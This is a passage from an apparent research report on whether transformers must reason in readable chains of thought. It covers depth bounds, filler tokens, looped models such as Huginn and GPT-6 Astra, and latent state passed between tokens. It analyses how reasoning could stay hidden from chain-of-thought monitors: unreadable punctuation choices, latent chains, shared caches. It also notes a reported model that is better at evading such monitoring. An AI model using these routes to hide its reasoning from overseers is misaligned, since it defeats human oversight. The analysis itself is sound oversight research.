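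Larger language models may use other methods. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports a mechanism in trained models that differs from the doubling construction. Two hops are too few for doubling to save much, so the result is weak evidence about longer trails.

A model can also have enough depth to solve a problem and still learn a rule of thumb that fails on some inputs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest route in such a graph has nine links. In the simplified transformer that the paper analyses, each layer triples the distance the network can trace, so two layers can reach exactly nine.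 The trained models had instead learned that two points with many links are probably connected. Adding layers didn't fix the failure.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. When two points are connected by a route too long for the network to trace, only a rule of thumb gives the right answer, so each such example strengthens the rule. When they removed graphs with such routes, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method.

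Hard examples can also make training difficult when the network is deep enough to solve them. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the prompt lists k shuffles and the model has to alternate them with k others learned during training. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this. But if every training example uses all k steps, either the number of examples or the running time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with k. This result applies to methods that learn from averages over many examples, a standard approximation of how neural networks are trained. Intuitively, a model that gets only some of the steps right does no better than chance, so partial progress doesn't reduce its error.

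Easier examples solve this problem. Wang and colleagues prove that if the training data also include versions with one step, two steps, four steps and so on, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially. In their test on the four-step version, a standard transformer learned the task from 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps, but failed when trained only on four-step examples.

The successful experiments on k-hop and shuffling also included easy examples. Sanford and colleagues mixed different numbers of hops, and Merrill and Sabharwal scored the models after every shuffle, so each long sequence also contained all the shorter problems. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often train on tasks of varying difficulty, so a monitor can't assume that a model will fail to learn a shallow method it is deep enough to run.

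## Problems where the written chain must keep growing

About twenty layers can, in principle, follow an unlocked trail of a million boxes. On some other problems, any fixed number of layers is eventually too few, so a model that gets no deeper has to write more as its input grows. Some proofs of this depend on unproved conjectures about circuits, while others need no conjecture but apply only to simplified transformers or to impossibly long prompts.

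### Problems believed to be inherently serial

Li and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no constant-depth circuits of polynomial size solve it on every input. The task depth S of such a problem grows without limit as inputs get longer. If we count depth in threshold gates, D stays fixed for a given model, so T must also grow to satisfy the bound T ≥ S/D − 1.

The problems most likely to force long chains are the P-complete ones, the hardest problems in P. A shallow computation can translate any problem in P into a P-complete one, so a low-depth circuit for any P-complete problem would give low-depth circuits for everything in P. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of finding the best plan in a Markov decision process, which is P-complete. If some problems in P need a depth that grows faster than any power of log n, as most theorists believe, then planning does too, and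 a fixed-depth planner must write a chain that grows at least that fast. A chain of polynomial length is enough. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers writing polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P.

### Bounds that need no conjecture

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives an unconditional lower bound on chain length from the total work a task requires. An ordinary computer can simulate a forward pass over n tokens in about n² steps. If every method for a task takes at least t(n) steps, the chain must therefore have at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because otherwise simulating the model would be a faster method. A task that requires n⁴ steps needs at least about n² tokens. A classical theorem guarantees that such tasks exist for any power of n. But for specific problems in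 P, almost nobody has proved a lower bound on time that grows faster than n, and a bound of n gives a minimum chain length of n/n², which is less than one token.

Other proofs assume limits on how the model moves information. With unique hard attention, each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture. He and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Amiri and colleagues that such a transformer needs a chain of length proportional to n to decide whether n bits contain an odd number of ones. This limit comes from the type of attention, not depth. Ordinary attention can count the ones by averaging over all positions, which puts the task in TC0. When He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to do this task in one pass, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy.

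Tomlinson and colleagues limit communication instead. In their model, we can cut the text at any point. To produce the next token, the model may use only a fixed number of bits summarising the text before the cut, plus a fixed number of tokens that attention picks out from it. Three tasks then need a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input:

- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
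- deciding whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a network contains a route between two points.

The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish. Both contain many decoy tokens that capture its attention. There are more possible beginnings than possible summaries of them, so two beginnings must share a summary. The model therefore receives the same information at every step, writes the same chain for both inputs, and gets one of them wrong.

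This bound allows unlimited computation on either side of the cut, so extra depth doesn't weaken it unless the depth also lets more information across. Whether the limit holds for real transformers is an empirical question. In the standard theory, a forward pass can determine whether ones outnumber zeros without a chain, because a single majority gate computes the answer. The odd-or-even task needs a long chain under hard attention, but it is easy when only the information crossing the cut is limited, because one bit summarises everything before the cut. Which tasks force a long chain therefore depends on how the theorist simplifies the transformer.

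Tomlinson and colleagues also tested commercial models on the three tasks. GPT-5.2's chains grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more, and accuracy fell substantially under a tight token limit. These results fit the theory, but a model that works through its input item by item out of habit would produce them too.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit for ordinary transformers with many layers. Their task is to apply L functions in turn, each to the result of the one before. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, states the theorem as follows. A transformer with L layers cannot do the task in one pass whenever

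H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads, d the number of values each head handles, p the number of bits per value, and n the prompt length. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, has 28 layers and 28 heads of 128 values at 16 bits each, so the left-hand side is 57,344. The right-hand side reaches that figure only when the prompt has about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. Even for a two-layer model with the same heads, the theorem rules nothing out until the prompt has about 10^1,218 tokens.

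### The ceiling of a task

Proofs that a model must fail on some input don't show how often it fails. He and colleagues therefore ask how accurate any transformer can be on average without the content of its chain.

Here, a task is a question together with a probability distribution over inputs of each length n. Circuits for the task have a fixed maximum depth and a maximum size, which may be any fixed power of n. The task's ceiling is the highest accuracy that any circuit within these limits can reach, even with random bits. The limits must be set before the ceiling is defined, because a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single input length.

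Running a transformer a constant number of times is equivalent to connecting a constant number of constant-depth circuits, which gives another constant-depth circuit. The accuracy ceiling for constant-depth circuits therefore also applies to the repeated runs. A task is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below one by a fixed margin as n grows, and maximally serial if its ceiling drops to the accuracy of guessing.

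In the main examples, the task is to find the combined effect of n randomly chosen operations. A shuffle is even if an even number of swaps can produce it.

| Operations | How many there are | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a dial with 60 positions | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| Even shuffles of four objects, each paired with a turn of a five-position dial | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
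| All shuffles of five objects | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The order of a dial's turns doesn't matter, so a shallow circuit can add them all at once. If shuffles of five objects can be odd or even, the circuit can count the odd ones to find whether the result is odd or even, which leaves 60 candidates instead of 120. It can do no better than guess when all the shuffles are even. Both accuracy limits for shuffles assume a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

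That conjecture implies only that a shallow circuit fails on some input, so He and colleagues need a further argument to show that it does no better than guessing on random ones. Suppose some shallow circuit did beat guessing on random lists of even shuffles. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, draw random even shuffles h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with the shuffle that undoes hᵢ₋₁, applies gᵢ, then applies hᵢ. The new list is completely random, so the circuit still beats guessing on it. When the new shuffles are combined, each hᵢ between the ends is undone by the next entry. Only h₀ and hₙ remain, and removing them turns the circuit's guess into a guess about the original list. Making many such guesses in parallel and comparing them almost always gives the right answer. A shallow circuit could therefore solve every list, which contradicts the conjecture.

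The ceiling depends on the distribution of lists as well as on the question. If nearly every list contains at most three even shuffles that move anything, a shallow circuit can find and combine them, so the ceiling is close to one even though the worst case is as hard as before.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems from the ceiling, and all of them hold however the model was trained.

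Necessity concerns what happens when someone replaces a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repeat of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, because the answer comes from a single pass over the input and the replacement text. The model may have made thousands of passes to write the original chain, but none of that work reaches the answer.

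The Depth theorem concerns whether a shallow circuit could write the chain in the model's place. Let η measure how much the circuit's chains differ from the model's. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to any set of chains, averaged over inputs. The theorem states that the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling by at most η. He and colleagues prove this by replacing the model's chains with the circuit's. This lowers accuracy by at most η, and by Necessity the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. If a model is 90 per cent accurate on long lists of even shuffles, where the ceiling is 1.7 per cent, then η must be at least 0.88 for any shallow circuit that imitates its chains.

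A transformer writes a chain of constant length in a constant number of passes, so the whole computation is still shallow. Therefore, no training method can compress the reasoning for a maximally serial task into a fixed number of tokens for all input lengths. Training can still remove any part of the chain that a shallow circuit could compute from the rest.

The theorem shows that the chain must keep growing but not how fast. For even shuffles of five objects, He and colleagues conjecture that the chain's length must be at least on the order of n/log n, where n is the number of shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about short chains rules out only lengths proportional to log n. For a million shuffles, n/log n is about 50,000 and log n is about 20, ignoring constant factors.

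Locality applies to the last step because the model gives its answer in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit that sees the input and the finished chain can therefore be at least as accurate as the model. Any serial work that raises accuracy above the ceiling must have happened while the model was writing the chain.

None of the theorems requires the chain to be in readable language or to give the model's real reasons. He and colleagues also consider programs that grade a chain in a single pass. Such a program can check a list of running results, because each follows from the previous result and the next shuffle. If the chain jumps straight to the final result, the program would have to do the missing serial steps itself, and a single pass is too shallow to do them.

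### Small transformers with a known ceiling

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers on the four tasks in the table. Some models learned to write the running result after every operation. When the operations were even shuffles of five objects, these models correctly answered essentially every list of up to 128 of them. When the researchers replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5 to 1.9 per cent, where guessing gives 1.7 per cent. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer were 71 to 80 per cent accurate with their chains and no better than guessing without them.

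Other models had to answer in one pass. During training they received the correct running result at every position, which is the strongest help available without a chain. On even shuffles of five objects, accuracy collapsed at 16 shuffles for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models were still 89 per cent accurate at 64. On long lists, two-layer models could track the running result for about 8 shuffles, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. The eight-layer models covered nearly 14 shuffles per layer, so they must have combined shuffles in groups instead of applying them one at a time.

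The theorems set an upper bound on accuracy, but trained models may fall short of it. On the task that pairs even shuffles of four objects with turns of a dial, the bound is 100%, yet models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 operations. They had learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and guess among them.

Training also explains why shortened chains failed in an experiment by He and colleagues. They trained four-layer models to write only every second running result, every fourth, and so on. These models all did no better than guessing, and only the full chain worked. Insufficient depth cannot be the reason, because four-layer models without a chain combined about 30 shuffles in one pass, while writing every second result requires combining only two.

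### Larger models without their chains

He and colleagues then described the shuffling task in words to Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, got 62 per cent of answers right for four even shuffles of five objects and 29 per cent for eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any length.

The drop shows that these models needed their chains, but not that every model would. It looks like the predicted fall to the ceiling, but accuracy also fell on tasks with a ceiling of one, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss and acknowledge that they were wrong. For four turns of a dial, Qwen3-32B fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. The models solved every version by stepping through the list and never used the available shortcut. Lists of four are also far too short for depth to matter,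 since two-layer models trained for the task could track about eight even shuffles.

The same caution applies to harder mathematics. When He and colleagues erased the chains of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.60. The models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On the AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems and 0.69 on the 2025 problems. Nobody knows how much of the loss on either benchmark a better-trained model of the same depth could avoid.

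Shuffling the sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, which fits Locality, because the model only needs to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling the tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33 per cent right, and that half already contained the answer for 38 per cent of the problems.

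We can learn little about a written chain from the accuracy lost when it is shuffled. He et al. construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. After the chain is shuffled, one still always answers correctly while the other's accuracy falls close to chance, because they differ only in how they read a chain that is out of order.

### Why filler tokens add width and not depth

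Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, seem to give a model more time to compute. *Let's think dot by dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) drew attention to them. On some tasks, filler tokens provide part of the benefit of a real chain of thought, and later work has measured these gains in large models.

A row of dots, like a longer prompt, adds columns but no rows to the grid of positions and layers. A dot carries no result back to the first layer, because its content was fixed before the computation began. The model could process all the dots in the same pass as the prompt, so a thousand of them leave D unchanged and don't count towards T in the bound.

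The extra positions can help when a task splits into many small checks. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a network could give each of the 161,700 possible triples its own position and test them all at once. The extra positions would be useless on the locked trail, where no step can start until the previous box is open. He and colleagues conclude that filler can replace a chain only on tasks with a ceiling of one. This holds only while the filler is fixed. If a model can choose between a dot and a comma, its choices can carry results forward, which makes the punctuation a chain of thought that nobody can read.

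Theorists call filler "padding". Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, report a result by Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers with both padding and loops. With enough padding and about (log n)^k loops, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class that polynomial-size threshold circuits solve at a depth proportional to (log n)^k. Padding provides the circuit's size, and loops provide its depth. If the number of loops is fixed, the transformers can solve only problems in TC^0, even with any polynomial amount of padding.

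### What loops gain over tokens, and what random sampling adds

Xu and Sato compare written tokens with latent thought, which is repeated computation on hidden vectors without writing anything. Li and colleagues' construction writes a token for each gate of a circuit, while a looped model can evaluate all the gates at one depth together, so its number of loops depends only on the circuit's depth. For a circuit 1,000 steps deep with 1,000 gates at each step, the written chain takes about a million tokens and the looped model needs on the order of a thousand loops. However, the looped model must be wider, because its number of parameters has to grow with the size of the circuit.

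If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, as most theorists believe, a model can solve problems with loops that it cannot solve with an equal number of written tokens. With about (log n)^k loops, it can solve everything in TC^k, but with the same number of tokens it can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). This is because a constant-depth circuit can compute any chain of logarithmic length, so it can compute a block of log n tokens at once, and the full chain contains only about (log n)^(k−1) such blocks.

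Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks that suit parallel methods. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding whether a route exists among 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
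| Finding the edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the first three tasks, eight loops roughly matched or beat 64 tokens, but on edit distance 64 tokens did slightly better. Xu and Sato also got full accuracy on 64 shuffles with only 32 tokens, using the better of two training methods. This supports the view that He and colleagues' half-length chains failed because of training.

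Randomness gives written chains an advantage over latent thought. A model usually samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so a chain can carry out a randomised method, such as trying random cases and counting how many succeed. Xu and Sato define latent thought as deterministic until the model produces an output token. They prove that, under this definition, chains of polynomial length can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot, and can sample from some distributions that latent thought cannot approximate.

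The example is counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D". An efficient randomised method can estimate the count to any chosen accuracy, but nobody knows an efficient deterministic one. The proof assumes that some counting problems of this kind have no efficient deterministic method. That assumption is doubtful, since many complexity theorists suspect that efficient algorithms never strictly need randomness. The proof also doesn't cover a looped model that receives random numbers as part of its input. The result therefore gives little reason to think that a developer couldn't hide this kind of work in the layers.

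### Choices that depend on earlier choices

Some tasks accept many answers, and the model only has to settle on one. Hellerstein argues in *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) that settling on an answer takes sequential steps, separate from those needed for computing. A commitment is an irrevocable choice that rules out some answers. Commitments that don't affect each other can happen in the same round. The determination depth, d, is the smallest number of rounds that leaves a single valid answer.

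Suppose the task is to write 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, where each word allows only ten particular words to follow it. Choosing from left to right takes 20 rounds and always works. A method with 17 rounds has to choose at least three words without knowing the previous word, and each guess has a 1 in 100 chance of fitting. The method would have to build about a million sequences in parallel to have a good chance of producing a valid one.

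From this, Hellerstein derives the bound T ≥ max(d, c), where c is the number of serial steps the computation itself requires. d and c are independent. In the word task, each choice is a simple table lookup, so nearly all the required steps come from d. A task with only one correct answer has a d of zero, however hard that answer is to compute.

The bound still allows depth to replace commitments, because a model can make several choices in a row inside its layers. But Hellerstein proves that if pass i uses cᵢ extra serial steps, the total number of serial steps, which is the sum of (1 + cᵢ) over all passes, is still at least d. For 20 words, four passes that each make five successive choices meet this limit exactly. Extra depth therefore replaces these commitments one for one, as on the locked trail.

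Depth might do better still. The proof assumes that the method guesses each word without checking which words the table allows after the previous one, but a transformer has the whole table in its prompt. Hellerstein acknowledges that a method with full knowledge of one particular table can settle everything in one round, and that T ≥ max(d, c) is not a theorem about any transformer architecture. For example, a model could always take the first permitted word. Each word would then determine the next, which turns the task into an unlocked trail, and pointer doubling could fix 1,024 words in ten rounds.

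Commitments are harder to avoid when they have to wait for outside events. Suppose an assistant must settle on one of three meeting dates, and somebody may still withdraw any one of them. If the assistant rules out two dates at once, that person might withdraw the third, leaving none, so the assistant has to rule out one date, wait, and then decide. Hellerstein proves that in such settings no amount of computation between rounds reduces the number of rounds. The assistant must therefore act more than once, and an observer can see each action, but the reasoning behind them can still stay in the layers.

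### No theorem gives a length for a real model

The results about ceilings hold for "sufficiently large" n, and He and colleagues note that this threshold may depend on the circuit's depth and size. A deeper model raises the threshold, but the theorems don't establish by how much. They also don't give the number of tokens that a particular model must write on a particular input.

Even shuffles of five objects show how wide this gap can be. Combining a sequence of them is maximally serial, so for any fixed depth the ceiling on accuracy eventually falls to chance as the sequence grows. But a million shuffles can be combined in only 20 rounds by merging neighboring pairs in each round, and a network with a few dozen layers could do this in one pass if training found the right weights. The theorem guarantees that such a network fails at some length, but that length may be far beyond any prompt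 it will receive.

Real models rely on their chains well before any theorem shows that they must. Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps. The model solved 23 per cent when it had to answer within 32 tokens and 91 per cent with a chain of thought. The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu cannot explain that difference, because it does not constrain the model at any prompt length that could physically exist. The difference depends on what this model learned to do in one pass, which further training could change.

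Most of these theorems also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer. A looped model that repeats its layers about log n times can combine n shuffles without writing a token, however large n is. For P-complete problems the number of loops would probably have to grow much faster, but the loops would be just as hidden from a monitor. The communication limits studied by Tomlinson and colleagues might still force a looped model to write some tokens, if real models obey them. Theorems that count only serial steps show that longer inputs need more steps, but a looped model can take all of those steps inside its layers.

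## Looped models and hidden state carried between tokens

Each time a looped transformer repeats its layers, D rises by a fixed amount, so the bound T ≥ S/D − 1 still applies, but the minimum T is smaller. Some newer designs also pass hidden state from one token to the next. D then grows with the length of the response, and the bound may no longer guarantee any readable text.

### Inside a looped transformer

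Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers, in three groups. To produce a token, the model goes through these steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into vectors of 5,280 numbers, one for each position.
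2. The model creates a second vector for each position, called the state, and fills it with random numbers.
3. It combines the state with the output of the opening layers and runs the result through a block of four layers. The output is the new state.
4. It repeats step 3 with the same weights until it has made r loops in all.
5. Two closing layers turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

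With r loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which gives 8 layers with one loop, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64. The number of parameters stays the same. The block receives the opening layers' output on every loop because a process that improves an answer step by step needs the question at every step. If the block received that output only once, the result would depend only on where the process started.

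Looping made a large difference on some tasks. With one loop, Huginn solved none of the GSM8K school maths problems. With 32 loops, it solved 35 to 42 per cent, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answer format. The prompts in both cases included worked examples with written reasoning, so the loops added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it.

On other tasks, extra loops stopped helping early. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. A looped model may therefore use far fewer serial steps than its effective depth allows.

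### Raising the loop count after training

To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to add layers and train them. A looped model can reuse its existing weights for another loop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists this as an advantage of a similar design, in which the number of loops can increase at run time without new parameters or longer text.

The extra loops help only if the block can improve a state that has already gone through many loops. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn to do this by drawing the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. By their formula, roughly one draw in twenty was above 64. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops. They could then run the finished model with 64 loops, and with that many loops a version with averaged weights solved 47 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

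Their first two attempts at training failed. In the first, each loop made the vectors at different positions more alike, until the model predicted the same thing at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third attempt succeeded after they changed how the layers rescale their vectors and cut the learning rate to a tenth.

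Later models have used fewer loops. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes two of the open-weight models in this table.

| Model | Layers in the repeated block | Loops | Effective depth in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | about 32 in training, up to 64 afterwards | 132 to 260 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |

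Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought only small gains, while slowing training and making it less stable. The September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two loops. It cites an experiment in which plain looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version could train with up to 12 loops, but became unpredictable when run with more than it had trained on. The post's author had an AI model summarise this literature and had not read most of the papers, so these details are less certain than the figures for Huginn.

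Extra loops also take more time and memory. Raschka points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and that looping mainly saves the memory needed to store weights. A transformer caches vectors from earlier positions so that attention can reuse them, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a looped model normally needs a separate set for each loop. With 32 loops, the repeated block needs 32 times as much cache as it would with one.

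### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew attention to the model's looped design. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared OpenAI's method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use of the method to keep the chain of thought legible.

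OpenAI's firmest public statement comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't give a number of layers or loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki promised more details later, and that he and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping. The statement about looping comes close to confirming that Astra is looped, but it is Kahn's paraphrase and not a technical disclosure.

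Later writers differ in how certain they are about the looped design. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but stresses that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it, and that the statement about depth would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treated the looped design as a fact. In November, Sheffield and colleagues wrote only that some reporting suggests it. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relays OpenAI's finding that Astra's November successor is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but that result doesn't show how either model is built.

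*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if an earlier model had 0.7 times GPT-4's depth and Astra has 1.9 times, Astra is about 2.7 times as deep as the earlier model. The minimum number of written tokens on a long serial task would then fall to about 37 per cent of the earlier model's minimum.

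The statement also doesn't specify whether "depth" covers the computation for one token or for a whole response. D is the same for both in an ordinary transformer with a readable chain, but the two values can differ by a factor of thousands in a model that passes hidden state between tokens.

### Whether looping is worse than ordinary depth

The bound is the same for 32 layers run twice as for 64 layers of the same size run once. According to the September post, there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of equal depth. The post also offers a guess that the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because repeated weights limit what it can compute. Raschka makes a similar comparison with size, saying that a larger ordinary model may also write fewer reasoning tokens because it does more work before each one, and that OpenAI already sells smaller and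 larger versions of the same model.

The concern is mostly about what developers might do next. A developer could train a model to use many loops, release it with only a few, and raise the number later under pressure from competitors. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained to use more loops than it runs now. Several of the experts Kahn consulted were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Sheffield and colleagues note that even doubling depth through looping would match years of growth in standard models.

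How many loops developers use will depend on whether the gains justify the extra computation, and so far the evidence favours a few. Huginn is the only one of these models to use dozens. Training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but it performed roughly like an early open model with 7 billion, except in maths and code, where it did better. Geiping and colleagues had the budget for only one full training run, so a developer with more resources might get better results from the same number of loops.

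Looping is therefore no worse than ordinary depth if the loop count is known and fixed. But a setting can change a looped model's depth, so a buyer or regulator can't check it once and rely on the result, as they can with an ordinary model's layers.

### Reading the state between loops

A monitor with access to a looped model's internals can learn something about each loop. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, its closing layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction of the next token. Geiping and colleagues saved time by stopping once two successive loops gave almost the same prediction. The model's score on a test of conversation barely changed, from 5.63 to 5.56. The model needed 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths.

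A developer could log the token the model predicts after each loop and give these predictions to a monitor alongside the chain of thought. In an informal test on Ouro-2.6B, the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95 per cent of the time. A monitor could focus on the few tokens where extra loops changed the prediction.

These predictions are much less useful than a written chain because the model doesn't depend on them. Between loops, the whole state goes back into the block. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers for each position, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each. A prediction chosen from its vocabulary of 65,536 tokens carries at most 16 bits. The rest of the state could hold a plan that doesn't affect the predicted word until the last loop.

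A prediction is also only one word, with no reason attached. If the predicted day changes from "Tuesday" to "Friday" on the third loop, the monitor can see the change but not its cause. Many of the changes in the Ouro test were only changes of phrasing.

A stable prediction also doesn't show that the computation has finished. Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's state moved from loop to loop. For many tokens it settled at one point, but for others it kept circling, as it did at the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. For a few tokens it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count loops. The researchers could describe these patterns but could not translate them into steps of reasoning.

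### When state passes from one token to the next

Looping adds rows to the grid, which has a column for each position and a row for each layer. Other designs add paths that carry hidden vectors, instead of readable tokens, between columns, and these paths can increase D much more.

Suppose a 60-layer model produces 1,000 tokens, and count each layer at each position as one layer-step. In an ordinary transformer, every step on a hidden path moves up one layer, so the longest hidden path has 60 layer-steps, however long the response is.

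If each layer also receives the state it produced at the previous token, a path can run along a row as well as up. A path from the bottom left of the grid to the top right makes 999 moves to the right and 59 upward, so it passes through 1,059 layer-steps.

In a continuous latent chain, such as Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds the last layer's vector at each position into the first layer at the next position, where an ordinary model would use a written token. Over 1,000 positions in a 60-layer model, this hidden path runs through 60,000 layer-steps.

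| Design with 60 layers | Longest hidden path after 1,000 tokens | After 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 | 60 |
| The same model looped four times | 240 | 240 |
| Recurrence along the sequence | about 1,060 | about 2,060 |
| Continuous latent chain | 60,000 | 120,000 |

For a task that needs 60,000 layer-steps in a row, the ordinary model has to write at least 999 tokens before its answer. Looping it four times reduces this to 249. The model with the latent chain can do the whole task without writing a readable token, and could do a task twice as long by running the chain for longer. The bound is much weaker in the last two designs because D is no longer fixed when the model starts work.

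The figure for recurrence along the sequence applies only if no shortcut exists. In Mamba, a recurrent design, each layer updates its state by a rule simple enough that two successive updates can merge into one. A network can therefore combine updates in pairs, as it can with shuffles, and cover 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. D is the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Sheffield and colleagues give Mamba only a moderately higher D than a comparable transformer, even when Mamba runs one token at a time. They reach a similar conclusion about DeltaNets, a related design used in the open-weight model Kimi-K3, but the increase is larger and they find it somewhat concerning.

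### Shared caches in looped models

A change that looks like routine engineering can make a looped model pass deep results between tokens. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of cache slots, which the loops used in rotation. With four slots, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 9 overwrites what loop 5 stored, and so on. After 32 loops, the first slot holds vectors from loop 29.

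The next token's first loop then reads that slot, which holds results from loop 29 of the previous token. These results have moved down the grid without passing through a written token. Korbak and colleagues assumed this was impossible when they argued that hard tasks force a model to think out loud. Each new token can add 28 loops, or 112 layers, to the hidden path. Over 1,000 tokens, the path can reach about 112,000 layer-steps, compared with 132 if the caches were separate. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

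Sharing the cache didn't harm Huginn, which scored 5.86 on the conversation test with four slots, slightly above its usual 5.63. But according to Raschka, sharing the cache between the Nanbeige model's two passes halved its size and made the model worse, so the developers released the version with separate caches. Developers still have a reason to try sharing, because separate caches use more memory, particularly with many loops. A monitor who knows that a model makes only four loops per token can't work out its hidden depth without also knowing how the model caches those loops.

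Huginn can also carry state forward by starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, which saves one or two loops. In principle this is also a continuous latent chain, but Huginn's state tends to follow much the same course whatever numbers it starts from, so a long calculation might not be preserved. D is the length of the longest path that the design allows, and information may be lost long before the end of that path.

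### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine a latent chain with ordinary text. A standard model discards its top-layer vector once it has used it to choose a token. Theirs keeps the vector and mixes it with the chosen token to make the next input:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

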